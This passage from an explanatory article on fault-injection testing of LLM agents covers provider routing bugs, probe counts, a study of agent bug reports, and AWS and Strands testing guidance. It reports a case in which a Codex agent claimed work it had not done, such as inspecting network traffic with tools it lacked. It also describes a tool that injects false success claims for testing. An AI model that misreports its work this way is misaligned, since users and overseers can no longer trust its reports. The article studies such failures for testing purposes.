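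2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.27

Anthropic doesn't specify whether its routing was sticky by account, by conversation or by something else. The airline can reduce the risk by sending both groups through the same account and access route and by assigning many separate customers to each group.

The injected fault can also change how the provider treats a conversation. If a broken flight search had made customers leave and return an hour later, the experimental group would have triggered the April reasoning bug more often than the control group. The extra failures would be a real consequence of the fault, but they would disappear once Anthropic fixed its software, so the same experiment a week later could produce a different result even if the airline had changed nothing.

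### What a tester can control

Using one specific model version throughout an experiment, where the provider allows it, prevents a new model from being swapped in under the old name. It would not have prevented the 2025 bugs, which were in the systems that served the models. Testers should also keep the agent's own program at one version and save its prompts and settings, since all three of the 2026 changes were in that layer.

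Regular probe tasks can show when the service has changed. These are fixed tasks with known answers that the airline runs every day without injecting anything. The number of probes matters. If a fraction *s* of conversations reaches a faulty server, the chance that at least one of *n* independent probes does so is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of reaching the affected server, the airline would need 18 probes when *s* is 16%, but 373 when it is 0.8%. These numbers assume that each probe starts a new conversation, because with sticky routing, all the messages in one conversation might go to the same server. If the affected server's answers are usually still correct, the airline would need many more probes to notice a difference.

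Probes must also resemble real use. A probe that started a new conversation every morning would never have revealed the reasoning bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A useful set would include long conversations, interrupted ones and ones with several tool calls. Some checks are simple enough to run on every reply. After the second 2025 bug, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, and an airline could check for them too.

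If the probes in both groups get worse, engineers can pause the experiment but may still not know the cause. Providers' notices can help, but they may be incomplete or late. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two resolved bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. It did not give the dates on which Opus 4.1 had been affected until its postmortem eight days later. A team that had run an experiment on that model in late August would have learned three weeks later that some of its data might be unusable.

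Early notices can be even vaguer. Eight minutes into an incident in October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected interfaces but did not specify whether replies were slow, missing or wrong.

A second LLM provider may not be an independent backup. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the three services failed on the same day and that their providers had identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the services may share a dependency that customers can't see. An experiment that disables one provider and leaves the other working would not test for a shared dependency.

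### Bugs between the model and its program

Public bug reports show what goes wrong when ordinary people use agents. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies "agent-reactive bugs", which appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the program around it handles that response badly.

The researchers collected 32,373 reports from four open-source projects, up to April 2026. Codex and Gemini-CLI are coding agents from OpenAI and Google, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. After filtering out reports that did not involve a model call or had attracted too little discussion, they read the remaining 3,037. Of these, 255 (8.4%) described agent-reactive bugs:

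| Symptom | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | Codex condensed a long session, lost track of the files it had edited and made a new plan |
| Crash | 71 | Gemini-CLI returned the same error to every later prompt, so the user could not continue |
| Error message instead of an answer | 34 | A CrewAI agent omitted a required name, and the user saw a raw Python error |
| Retry loop | 33 | Gemini-CLI kept trying to replace text that was not in the file |
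| Hang | 9 | Codex went on waiting after a command had timed out |

In some silent errors, the agent reported work it had not done. In one case, Codex said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no access to the tools needed for this, and the log contained no such calls. The user could discover the false report only by comparing it with the log.

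The most common trigger was a model that did not follow its instructions, which caused 67 of the bugs, 54 of them silent. Tool calls with unexpected values caused another 62, and replies in the wrong format caused 49. The effect often depended on the agent's program, so the same model output can cause a visible crash in one agent and wasted work in another. When a model supplied unexpected values, LangChain agents crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while Gemini-CLI usually passed the error back to the model, which led to a retry loop in 13 of 29 cases.

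Breaking a tool would not reproduce many of these bugs, because the model's output triggers them. Chen and colleagues suggest recording the output that caused a bug and feeding it back to the program in later tests. Engineers could then check a repair without waiting for the model to produce the same output again.

The 8.4% is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a problem. The ranking of symptoms depends on which projects were chosen. Codex accounted for 56 of the 108 silent errors and only two crashes, so without it crashes would be the most common symptom, by 69 to 52. However, people can report a silent error only if they notice it, so the true number is probably higher. Silent errors make up 42% here, about twice the 19% in the fault profile that Iannillo and colleagues drew from reports on MCP servers, but those reports concerned failing tools.

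Users and developers often disagreed about where to fix a problem. In 168 of the 255 cases, users proposed a change to the program or complained about it. Developers merged a change in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In one dispute, Codex had overwritten a user's edits, and the user suggested that it check whether a file had changed before editing it. A developer at OpenAI replied that the team had tried this and that the problem had to be solved in the model. A company that depends on such an agent may have to add the check itself.

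### What AWS and Strands recommend

Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends that customers inject faults into their agents at least once a month and hold a quarterly "game day" on which staff practise responding to failures. Before each fault is injected, AWS says engineers should write down which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take. It also wants a failed test to block the release of new software.

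It also recommends running these experiments outside production. This protects customers, but it differs from the Netflix method, which uses real traffic to expose problems that don't appear in a copy of the system.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* covers two kinds of failure besides broken tools and models. Orchestration failures arise between agents, for example when messages arrive twice or two agents wait for each other. Business-process failures occur when every component works but something has changed in the surrounding organisation, such as a late approval or a new data format from another department. AWS warns that in such cases monitoring can show a healthy system while the results are wrong.

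This advice is sensible and covers more than most of the experiments on agents do. But AWS reports no results from following it, so there is no evidence that monthly tests prevent more incidents than quarterly ones. The two pages also give no sample sizes, which matter if a test can block a release. An agent that handles each of 50 scenarios correctly 95% of the time would pass all 50 only about 8% of the time if each were run once, so engineers would either block nearly every release or learn to ignore the test.

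Releases should therefore depend on a pass rate with a margin, but testing this is expensive. The five-point margin in the airline example needed about 790 runs in each group. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, running both groups would cost roughly $8,000 to $24,000 per fault every month.

Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, includes software for fault injection. The framework's *Chaos Testing* describes how engineers can make a tool time out, return an error or return damaged data, or replace the model's answer with a refusal or nothing. An option adds a fault-free copy of every test case. The settings for damaged data control how much of a reply to alter but not how long the fault lasts, so distinguishing brief faults from permanent ones takes extra work.

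The software can make a tool report that its input was invalid, but it never alters the model's tool calls. So it can't test how the program handles a bad value from the model, which is the second most common trigger in the bug reports.

One of the model effects adds a confident claim of success to the agent's final answer. Strands suggests combining it with a broken tool to see whether the user learns of the failure. This can test whether a later check catches a false claim, but not whether the agent is honest, because the injector wrote the claim.

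Strands Agents also provides three scores, for how well the agent explains a failure, how much of the task it completes and how sensibly it tries to recover. Separate scores are better than a single success rate. But the explanation and recovery scores default to 0.5 when nothing fails, so an agent that handles every fault perfectly would score higher with faults (1) than without them (0.5). Only the completion score can be compared directly with the control. The documentation explains how to run tests but reports no findings about any agent.

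### The missing live experiment

In 2025, Owotogbe proposed three stages of further work on chaos engineering for groups of agents. The first is to review existing methods and identify how such systems fail. The second is to build a framework and try it in simulations and on live deployments. The third, with the consulting firm Deloitte, is to find out whether chaos experiments could help auditors certify that a system is robust.

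The only result in the plan is a literature review. Owotogbe plans to isolate failures in sandboxes, so even the work on deployed systems may not expose real customers to faults. The proposed measurements include response times, error rates and processor use, along with users' experience and the effect on the business. The technical measures alone could miss a false confirmation.

None of these sources reports a fault experiment with a control group on live agent traffic. The agent studies by Iannillo, Rabanser, Zhu and their colleagues had control groups, but they used test tasks and involved no real customers. Netflix's published experiments used control groups on live traffic, but they tested ordinary services. Companies may have run such experiments on live agents without publishing them.

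Anthropic's routing bug accidentally came close to providing the missing combination. For a month, some live Claude Code sessions went to the wrong servers while others went to the right ones. If Anthropic kept routing records, it could compare how often sessions in each group ended in failure. The postmortem doesn't include this comparison, which would be fair only if the routing was unrelated to what users asked for.
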